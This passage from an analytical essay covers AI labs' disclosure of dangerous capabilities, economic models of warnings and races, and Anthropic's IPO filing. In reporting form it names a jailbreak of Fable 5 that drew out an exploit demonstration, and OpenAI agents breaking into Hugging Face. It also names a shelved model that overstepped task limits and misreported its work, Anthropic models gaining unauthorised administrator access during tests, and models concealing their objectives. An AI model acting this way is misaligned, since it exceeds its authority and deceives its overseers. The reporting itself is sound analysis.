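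On May 22, Anthropic published its own figures in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), reporting that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with the older model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious in those projects. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious, so the model's severity ratings were too high for more than a third of the sample.

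Repairs were slower. Developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. Most of the reports were recent, but if attackers had obtained a similar model that month, they could have found many of the same flaws before developers fixed them.

The research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on June 11 in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group distinguished between finding flaws and exploiting them, two skills in which Anthropic had claimed a leap.

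To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Several tests were also too easy to distinguish the two models.

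The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret, because no public benchmark was still difficult enough to measure this ability. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may not be due entirely to the new model, because Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

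Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Curl is an unusually hard test because people have audited it so heavily, and the model may have helped more with other software.

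Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype. Its ability to exploit flaws had clearly jumped, while its advantage in finding them was probably mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. That is still useful, because the people who check and repair flaws were already overloaded.

### The release and the government's order

In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos Preview. On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the programme. A week later, 18 days after the statement about safeguards, it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to its partners.

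On June 12 the US government issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details, but that officials appeared worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5.

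Anthropic now had to convince people that its model was less alarming than they thought. It argued that its safeguards had reduced Fable 5's risks to about the level of other models on the market, and that the jailbreak produced only routine work that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. This doesn't contradict the April warning, which was about a model without those safeguards. But it was a difficult message for a company that had spent two months warning the public how dangerous this class of model could be. The earlier warning may have made officials quicker to act on a small finding, although this is a guess.

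A few days later, Thompson asked in Stratechery why a company that considers its technology so dangerous would fight a government for "doing exactly what you claim to want". Anthropic's statement partly answers this. The company supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts, and it said this order had no such basis. Thompson also thought that people who considered the model too weak to justify the order were missing the point, because a later model would be powerful enough.

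The order ended through negotiation. Anthropic later said the order had resulted from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding work. According to Anthropic, CAISI, the government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

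On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a first group of users. This group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had worked with the government to address the risks. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

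At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove points out that the company had just filed to go public, and that investors would worry if officials could switch off its products at any time.

### Weighing the marketing charge

An event helps to decide between two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does:

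$$\frac{P(\text{worried} \mid \text{event})}{P(\text{advertising} \mid \text{event})} = \frac{P(\text{worried})}{P(\text{advertising})} \times \frac{P(\text{event} \mid \text{worried})}{P(\text{event} \mid \text{advertising})}$$

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Anthropic was mainly worried or mainly advertising. The reader sees a 90% chance that a worried company would offer defenders free access, and a 60% chance that a company seeking publicity would, because generosity makes good publicity. The offer is then 1.5 times as likely if Anthropic was worried, which raises the probability that it was worried from 50% to 60%. Even a $100 million programme should therefore change this reader's mind only a little.

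| | If Anthropic was mainly worried | If it was mainly advertising | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | It gives up sales it could have made | It gives up little and gains customers | No general sale for nine weeks; free credits, then a high price |
| Help to defenders | Many flaws found and fixed | Famous partners and a few good stories | Over 10,000 serious flaws found; many open-source ones still unpatched in May |
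| Timing of release | When safeguards are ready | When it suits sales | 18 days after saying that no company had good enough safeguards |
| Outside tests | A real jump in dangerous ability | Ordinary progress | A jump in exploiting flaws, an unclear gain in finding them |

Anthropic's lost revenue is hard to estimate. Thompson notes that demand for computing exceeds supply across the industry, so the company might have had to ration a large, expensive model anyway. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value, since list prices normally include a profit. Anthropic raised money in May at a $965 billion valuation, while the model was still off the market. Holding the model back clearly didn't deter investors, though nobody can tell how much of that valuation was due to Mythos Preview.

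The help to defenders is better evidence of real concern, because a publicity campaign would need only a few impressive discoveries and some well-known partners. This effort also included a scan of 1,000 open-source projects, most of which few customers have heard of. Outside firms checked the results and revealed that many severity ratings were too high.

Critics have a stronger case on timing. The June launch was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it hoped to release this class of model eventually. But if no company had adequate safeguards on May 22, as Anthropic said, it must have finished and tested its own very quickly. This is possible, since it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. The May statement may also have been more pessimistic than the company's view at the time, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is true.

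The outside tests rule out the charge that Anthropic made up the danger. They can't establish whether it issued the warning to promote the model, because a real ability makes an even better advertisement than an invented one. Thompson, who has some sympathy with the cynics, accepts that the cautious release was justified but thinks Anthropic's safety policies also serve its business.

Another test is which parts of the announcement defenders needed. Software makers outside the programme had to know that attackers would soon have better tools, so that they could prepare to fix flaws faster. They didn't need the chart of the model's scores on general coding tests, which makes more sense as advertising or as the information that developers publish about any new model. Altman seems to have been right that the warning was effective marketing, but the evidence doesn't show that marketing was the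 main reason for it.

### OpenAI slows one model and shelves another

On August 7, a few months after Altman's remark, OpenAI issued a similar warning that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

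On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the critical rating in *Path to Astra*. It acknowledged that the flaws in ExploitBench might have been in Astra's training data, so it also tested Astra on 20 more recent flaws, where it still did far better than the previous model. OpenAI launched Astra two days later. The slogan in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) refers to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. At first, only a small group of testers got access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, much as with Mythos Preview.

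Less than four weeks had passed since the August warning. OpenAI had never announced a release date, so outsiders couldn't measure how long it had delayed the launch. It did report that after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and didn't restart one large training run for future versions until August 28. These pauses are hard to explain as marketing, because they slowed the company's research and few customers would have noticed them.

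OpenAI then confirmed on September 28 that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model was due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex the following month. It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within the limits of a task and one of reporting what it had done.

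The timing was commercially awkward. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a company would normally want to show a new model. OpenAI could still gain a reputation for caution, which had some value after the break-in. The decision also came during what NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes as a broader industry push to slow the development of autonomous systems until safety measures catch up.

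But this warning was a poor advertisement for the model, because hardly anyone wants an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. By contrast, companies will pay for an agent that is very good at finding flaws in software, and hearing that it is dangerous may make them want it more.

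## Choosing what to disclose, and to whom

OpenAI could probably have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without announcing it, since customers had never used the model. Its announcement was a voluntary disclosure, meaning one that no law requires. A well-known economic theory predicts that companies will disclose even unflattering facts, because customers assume the worst about a company that stays silent. Several of the theory's assumptions fail for AI safety, and the most awkward problem is that competitors also read the disclosures.

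### How silence gives a seller away

Suppose developers sell models whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own model's quality and can prove it for free, and customers pay what they think a model is worth. If every developer stays silent, customers pay 50, the average. Any developer above 50 then earns more by publishing its model's quality. Once those developers have published, customers know that the remaining models are between 0 and 50, so they pay only 25 for them. Developers above 25 then publish too, customers pay 12.5 for the models that remain, and this continues until only the worst developer has no reason to publish.

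Economists call this unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the result in 1981. It suggests that governments needn't force companies to disclose if disclosure is cheap and customers can verify it.

Now suppose that proving quality costs 20, because the developer has to pay outside testers. At first only developers above 70 publish, since only they keep more than 50 after paying. The silent ones now average 35, so developers above 55 publish, then those above 47.5. The process stops at the quality $x$ where publishing and silence pay the same:

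$$x - 20 = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad \text{so } x = 40.$$

When proof costs 20, a developer whose model has a quality of 40 nets 20 whether or not it publishes. Developers below 40 stay silent, so customers can't tell a model of quality 35 from one of quality 5. The cutoff is always twice the cost, so if proof costs 50 or more, nobody publishes.

Customers also have to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, with 324 people playing a game of 45 rounds. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. That player earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. Senders should reveal any number of 2 or more by the logic of unraveling, so the other player should take silence to mean 1.

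About 95% of senders whose number was 4 or 5 revealed it, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet. Silence was the better choice for them because the other players guessed too high when they heard nothing. Behaviour matched the theory's prediction only when participants swapped roles at random and learned the true number after every round. Late in the session, giving participants general statistics about how often people disclosed wasn't enough.

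Customers of AI companies rarely get that kind of feedback. If a launch post leaves out how well a product resists hidden instructions, a business may never find out, or may find out only when it is attacked.

### Where AI safety departs from the theory

Customers can compare products easily only if sellers report quality on the same scale. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat such standardisation as a distinguishing feature of disclosure, and they trace voluntary grading in the United States back to 1848, when the Chicago Board of Trade set up a system for wheat. AI safety has no agreed scale. Developers choose many of their own tests, and a customer who doesn't know that a test exists can't notice that its result is missing. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a buyer a chart on which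 one model has the lowest lifetime cost. The buyer doesn't know which other charts the salesman could have shown.

Verification is also expensive. To check a developer's figures, an outsider needs expertise, computing power and access to the model, and the developer may have to remove details that would help attackers. In the example above, these costs would raise the cutoff and leave more developers silent.

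A developer can also avoid bad news by not running a test. Jin and colleagues mention this among several strategic reasons for silence that other economists have studied. Another is that publishing a good result today makes silence harder to explain later if the next result is bad. For example, a developer that puts resistance to hidden instructions in every headline will find it hard to leave out that result without explanation when a new model does worse.

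Unraveling also requires customers who would pay for the quality in question. A developer with an excellent classifier for weapons requests gains little by proving how good it is, since few customers would pay for one.

All this makes silence more common than the theory predicts, but weaker developers would still be the main ones to stay silent. Competition can reverse that pattern, because if disclosure helps a rival catch up, the developer with the biggest lead loses the most by disclosing.

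### A warning with a rival in the audience

Ding studies a lab that has found a dangerous ability in its own AI model and must decide whether to warn the public, knowing that a rival lab will hear the warning. The numbers here are invented, but they satisfy the conditions of Ding's model.

The lab starts with private information. Its tests find verifiable evidence of a hazard with probability $p = 0.2$. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the lab's research is advanced with probability $q = 0.6$ if there is a hazard and $q_0 = 0.1$ if there isn't. Issuing a warning costs the lab $k$, because it must validate the finding and coordinate with others. This cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $C = 5$.

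If the lab has evidence of a hazard, it either warns others or stays silent. It can't fake a hazard. When it warns, it proves that the danger is real but doesn't mention its own progress. Defenders respond, for example by patching software. The rival then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, perhaps by bringing forward a training run.

Accelerating earns the rival $v - c - h$ after a warning. Here $v$ is the commercial value of moving early, which is 2 if the warning lab is advanced and 1 if it isn't. Hurrying costs $c = 1.2$, and the confirmed hazard adds a risk cost of $h = 0.2$. The rival therefore gains 0.6 by chasing an advanced lab and loses 0.4 by chasing any other. It breaks even if it believes there is a 40% chance that the lab is advanced:

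$$u = \frac{c + h - v_L}{v_H - v_L} = \frac{1.2 + 0.2 - 1}{2 - 1} = 0.4$$

The lab that warns has a payoff of $b - k - Kx$. Here $b$ includes the benefit of preventing an accident and any outside reward for reporting, $x$ is the chance that the rival accelerates, and $K$ is the damage to the lab if it does. $K$ is 2 for an advanced lab, which has a valuable lead to lose, and 1 for any other lab.

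Let $b$ be 1.4. If the rival never reacted to warnings, both kinds of lab would warn whenever the cost was below 1.4. Then 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated after a warning, an advanced lab would never warn, because it would lose 2 to gain 1.4. Only the other kind of lab would then warn, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate in response.

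The rival therefore accelerates some of the time. Ding proves that if warnings occur at all, there is only one equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. When $q$ is greater than $u$, as it is here, the chance of acceleration is

$$x = \min\left(1, \frac{b}{b^\dagger}\right), \qquad b^\dagger = K_H + \frac{(1-q)\,u\,(K_H - K_L)}{q - u} = 2.8$$

With $b = 1.4$, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. An advanced lab warns only if its reporting cost is below 1.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4, which happens 8% of the time. Any other lab warns if its cost is below 0.9, which happens 18% of the time. Advanced labs have equally good evidence and face the same reporting costs, but they stay silent more often because they have more to lose.

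A government might try to get more warnings by rewarding them. This is what happens if the reward raises $b$ from 1.4 to 2.1:

| | $b$ = 1.4 | $b$ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report a hazard | 8% | 12% |
| Other labs that report a hazard | 18% | 27% |
| Share of all hazards reported | 12% | 18% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Rival's belief that the warning lab is advanced | 40% | 40% |
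| Accelerations per 1,000 hazards | 60 | 135 |

The higher reward leads more of the advanced labs to issue warnings, which would make warnings a stronger sign of progress. The rival responds by accelerating more often, which deters just enough advanced labs to bring its belief back to 40%. An official who monitored only the warnings would see 50% more of them, all true and from the same mix of labs, and might call the policy a success without noticing that accelerations had more than doubled.

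### When rewards make accidents more likely

Whether the extra warnings are worthwhile depends on how much they protect people. Suppose a public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 2.5 percentage points and an acceleration by the rival raises it by 4. A warning then does more good than harm as long as the rival accelerates less than 62.5% of the time. A warning is also worth 0.5 to the lab even without an outside reward, because an accident would hurt the lab too.

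Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in this model. A lab that warns pays the reporting cost, is hurt by its rival's response, and gains only a lower chance of an accident, so it wouldn't warn if doing so made an accident more likely. The reduction is no longer guaranteed if the lab benefits from warning in other ways, which Ding says include publicity, subsidies, and legal protection for companies that report. If the warning about Claude Mythos Preview attracted customers, as critics of Anthropic suspected, Anthropic's decision to give it doesn't show that it reduced risk on balance.

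Some reward can still be useful, because a lab ignores the harm that an accident would do to everyone else and so warns too rarely. These are the results for the example under several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Hazards that defenders hear about | Chance of acceleration after a public report | Accidents per 1,000 hazards, compared with no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, no reward | 4% | 18% | 0.8 fewer |
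| Public warnings, reward of 0.375 | 7.5% | 31% | 0.9 fewer |
| Public warnings, reward of 0.9 | 12% | 50% | 0.6 fewer |
| Public warnings, reward of 1.6 | 18% | 75% | 0.9 more |
| Public or confidential, reward of 0.9 | 26% | 5% | 5.8 fewer |
| Compulsory public reports | 100% | 100% | 15 more |
| Compulsory confidential reports | 100% | No public reports | 20 fewer |

The best reward for public warnings alone is 0.375. At rewards this low, there is also an equilibrium in which no lab ever warns, because each expects a warning to make its rival accelerate. This equilibrium passes one of the several tests economists use to judge whether such expectations are reasonable, and fails another.

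Compulsory public reports do badly because they remove the choice that made warnings hard to interpret. The rival now knows that 60% of reports come from advanced labs, so it always accelerates. This result depends partly on the chosen numbers. If acceleration added 2 points of risk instead of 4, compulsory publication would prevent accidents. The compulsory rows also assume that labs keep testing as before, although a lab that must report every hazard has a reason to look less hard for them.

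### Confidential reports

The confidential arrangements do better because the rival doesn't learn about every report. Suppose a lab can also tell a limited group of defenders in secret. This reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 2.5. The lab gets the same outside reward of 0.9 either way, so a confidential report is worth 1.3 to it and a public warning is worth 1.4.

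Advanced labs now split between public warnings and confidential reports, while the others continue to warn in public. If the rival took a public warning as a sign that a lab was behind, it would stop reacting to these warnings, and advanced labs would have no reason to accept the lower return of a confidential report. So in equilibrium, advanced labs still send 40% of the public warnings, and the rival accelerates after only 5% of them, down from 50%. In Ding's own illustration, a confidential channel cuts this rate from about 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

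The confidential channel also makes large rewards safer. If the reward is the same for both channels, raising it doesn't make the public channel more attractive than the confidential one, so the chance of acceleration stays at 5%.

Software security has long used a confidential channel of this kind. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and usually publishes it after 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, explain that this works only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves before then. AI agents can increasingly find flaws independently, and attackers can now turn a published patch into an attack in hours rather than days or weeks. Secrecy still keeps information from a rival, but it gives defenders less time than it used to.

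Disclosing only to defenders may not keep the information from the rival either. In the model, the rival isn't one of the defenders. But Google was one of the original partners in Project Glasswing, and its subsidiary Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic. A developer that wants to protect the most widely used software can hardly avoid telling companies that build rival AI models. A contract can restrict what those companies do with the information, but their executives will still know that a competitor has reached a new level of capability.

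### How well the model fits real labs

In the model, a warning reveals only that a hazard exists, and the rival has to guess the rest. Real warnings reveal much more. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, included coding test scores, so a competitor could see its progress directly. Because each warning includes such evidence, withholding by advanced labs has less effect on what rivals believe.

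The model also has a single rival that makes one decision. If the rival's costs vary in ways the lab can't see, its belief rises a little with the reward, but the main result still holds. The assumption that the rival can still catch up is more important. If the leader were too far ahead, news of its progress would discourage the rival, and advanced labs would have more reason to warn.

It is uncertain whether safety warnings have made any real lab speed up. OpenAI expanded its programme of special access for cyber defenders a week after the Mythos announcement, but the programme had existed since February, and giving defenders better tools isn't the kind of acceleration that causes the harm. Ding concedes that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. Mathematics provides a clearer example of a lab reacting to a competitor. OpenAI reported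 starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that news of progress can quickly redirect a lab's research, though the news in this case wasn't a safety warning.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the assumption about what rivals do when they think they are behind. Participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, where the unsafe choice brought faster progress but a growing private risk. Falling behind drove them towards the unsafe choice. A warning that makes a competitor feel behind could have the same effect, although people playing a game have far less at stake than a company.

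A confirmed hazard might also deter a real company less than one would hope. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a large enough market race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve it.

### Does it help if competitors know more?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of AI races in which knowing more about the teams' skill can raise the risk of disaster. Each team can get ahead by skipping safety precautions. The team with the highest score, its skill minus its level of precaution, builds the first powerful AI, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster is. Suppose there are two teams, each would find a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and differences in skill matter up to twice as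 much as precautions. The risk of disaster is then zero if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows its competitor is close behind has a reason to skip precautions. But when the teams are less hostile and skill matters little, it can be safer for each team to know both skills than to know only its own.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by modeling how firms react to each other over time. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this by advancing only as fast as safety research does, which the paper calls pacing. Each firm is tempted to break away, but knows that its competitor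 will start racing once it notices.

If competitors see only released models, a firm can race in secret. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development and internal models stay hidden for six months, a firm that breaks away gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its competitor can respond. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. The paper therefore suggests that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress early, such as through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company. Openness can't sustain pacing when the danger is too low to worry the firms, and they may both end up racing even with full openness.

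The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions about what firms can do with the information. In the models by Ding and by Armstrong and colleagues, nobody can punish a competitor later, so the information only helps a firm decide how hard to compete. In the pacing model, firms use it to check that a competitor is keeping to a slower speed. The pacing model became more relevant in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for such pacing and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If the companies are serious, regular reports on internal progress may do more to restrain them than to provoke them. A single dramatic warning, with no agreement in place, looks more like the situation that worries Ding.

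A developer can also decide who gets the model itself first. Landolt and colleagues simulate a contest between attackers looking for software flaws and defenders trying to fix them. Defenders need longer because they have to build, test and distribute a patch, so giving both sides a better model at the same time barely helps the defenders and leads to more attacks. For an upgrade from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best policy in the simulation is to give defenders about 168 days of exclusive access, which cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per round. Anthropic waited 63 days before releasing a model of this class to the public, though it added safeguards that the simulation doesn't include.

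The exact number deserves little weight because the researchers estimated the models' abilities by asking GPT-5.1 to play a panel of five security experts, and they had to assume how much each week of delay costs the developer. Early access for defenders was still the best policy in at least 80% of the simulations for every pair of models they tried. They left out competition between labs, so the result doesn't account for a rival releasing a similar model while the first developer waits.

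### What rivals learn and what the public misses

How a developer presents a safety feature affects what competitors learn from it. If a developer says only that it has assessed its browser agent as the law requires, competitors learn almost nothing. They learn more if its safety framework is specific. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's highest cyber risk rating, anyone who had read the definition of that rating knew roughly what the model could do.

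If the developer advertises that hidden instructions almost never mislead its agent, and publishes a score, competitors learn that this level of protection is achievable, and their customers will start asking for it. Competitors may then work harder, but on a safety feature, which is a much better outcome than the one in Ding's model. The danger warning is the presentation most likely to provoke a race for capability, because competitors learn from it that the agent is skilled enough to do serious damage.

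Careful wording in a launch post won't hide much from competitors, because they also read the system card. A developer that wants to keep something from them has to disclose it through a different channel, which usually keeps it from the public too.

| Channel | Who can respond | What competitors learn | What the public can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Anyone | The danger, and some of the developer's progress | Technical details, and hazards that nobody reported |
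| Confidential report to defenders | The chosen companies | Nothing, unless they are among the recipients or someone leaks it | The danger, and who was left without protection |
| Report to a regulator only | Officials, and whoever they tell | Nothing, unless it leaks | The danger, and whether officials did anything |

Even when developers can warn publicly, the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that there is no hazard. In the example with a reward of 0.9 and no confidential channel, labs report only 12% of hazards, so a member of the public who hears nothing should lower their estimate of the chance of a hazard only from 20% to 18%. Advanced labs, which the public has most reason to watch, account for 63% of the unreported hazards but only 40% of the warnings.

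Confidential reports protect people without informing them. In the example with a confidential channel, defenders learn of about one in ten of the hazards that the public never hears about, and outsiders can't tell which ones. Ding also finds a possible equilibrium in which every report is confidential. By the same arithmetic, it would prevent 5.2 accidents per 1,000 hazards, nearly as many as the mixed arrangement, but the public would hear no warnings. A small software company that wasn't chosen to receive the reports would have no reason to hurry its repairs.

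A report sent only to a regulator hides even more and may protect nobody, because officials can't patch a browser. They have to pass the information on or order the developer to act, and California's confidential summaries of the risks from internal models depend on officials doing so. But a regulator that receives every developer's results can compare what a company found with what it told the public, which defenders can't do. Ding recommends pairing voluntary warnings with compulsory confidential test records, held by an oversight body or an outside evaluator, because no one can tell from the published warnings alone which findings developers withheld.

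## Keeping statements to buyers, investors and governments consistent

A regulator with confidential test results can catch a developer contradicting itself, but so can anyone with a grievance who compares its launch posts, executives' essays and share prospectus, all of which are public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic has warned investors that its own public statements about AI risks "may be used against us ...".

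A developer can cover different topics for different audiences, since a hospital asks about error rates and a shareholder asks about revenue. But the facts, and the company's confidence in them, should stay the same from one document to the next.

### What Anthropic told investors

The fullest example so far is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on October 26, 2026, which contains the prospectus for the company's first sale of shares to the public. On the cover, Anthropic explains that it is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors therefore have notice, before they buy shares, that Anthropic may spend more on safety than they would like.

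Anthropic says in its prospectus that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract business buyers, which is the capability frame in cautious legal language. It also says, without contradiction, that its precautions could slow its gains against rivals. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the filing also covers Anthropic's trouble over Fable's data retention, a case where a safeguard put off business customers.

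Anthropic also warns investors of danger in its S-1 filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its acknowledgement that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, which may make it less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst AI catastrophes.

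Another risk comes from the company's statements themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic says its positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The company also tells investors that it expects to continue its political advocacy.

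### Why companies write differently in a prospectus

A misleading prospectus can cost a company far more than a misleading launch post. Under US securities law, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus contained a materially false statement or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If a concealed safety problem pushed the shares a quarter below the offer price, those buyers could claim up to about $20 billion. Under California's SB 53, the penalty for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is at most $1 million.

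The law also limits what a company can say while it prepares an offering. When Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft in June, it published a notice of a few sentences, gave no price or number of shares, and stressed that the notice wasn't an offer to sell anything.

Companies can be sued for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over a warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data, because the company allegedly already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Anthropic seems to have written its prospectus with this risk in mind, stating that its public positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from powerful politicians.

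*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed misbehaviour by four of its models, which had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

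### The same subjects in public essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes more bluntly for the public. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he said that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". In September, Amodei (2026) discussed the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

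After the share sale, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also wrote, in brackets, that the company would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, a statement that matters more to shareholders than to most of his readers.

| Subject | Amodei's essays | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
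| The danger | More capable agents might take over the internet in 6–12 months | AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks |
| Using AI to build better AI | Pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | The core business plan, according to Mowshowitz |
| Slowing down | The industry must slow its progress | Anthropic won't do so alone, according to Mowshowitz |
| Cost of safety | Anthropic has given up revenue and would stop if necessary | Precautions could slow its gains against rivals |

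The statements about slowing down are more consistent than they first appear. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to act alone only in hosting outside evaluators, and said the rest of his plan needed cooperation from other companies and governments. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus.

The statements about using AI to build better AI are harder to reconcile. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" in the filing and tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. Yet in his September essay Amodei questions whether companies should pursue it, and in November he proposed legal speed limits to keep the loop from closing fully. A company can consistently compete under today's rules while asking for stricter rules for everyone. But someone who reads only the essays may think that Anthropic is holding back, and someone who reads only Mowshowitz's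 account of the business plan may not realise that the chief executive wants Congress to restrict this work. Anthropic could avoid both misunderstandings by saying in each document that it is doing the work and wants the law to limit it.

A developer's position can also change over time. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's image as a supporter of regulation with its record in California, where it opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the much weaker SB 53. "Opposed" is a little too strong, because Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and later told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei now wants laws that require testing and audits, although in 2024 the company argued that AI testing was too immature for prescriptive law. He attributes his new urgency to drastically faster AI progress since about the summer of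 2026. Because he gives a date, a government can judge whether the facts changed or only the company's interests did.

### Does the prospectus play down the danger?

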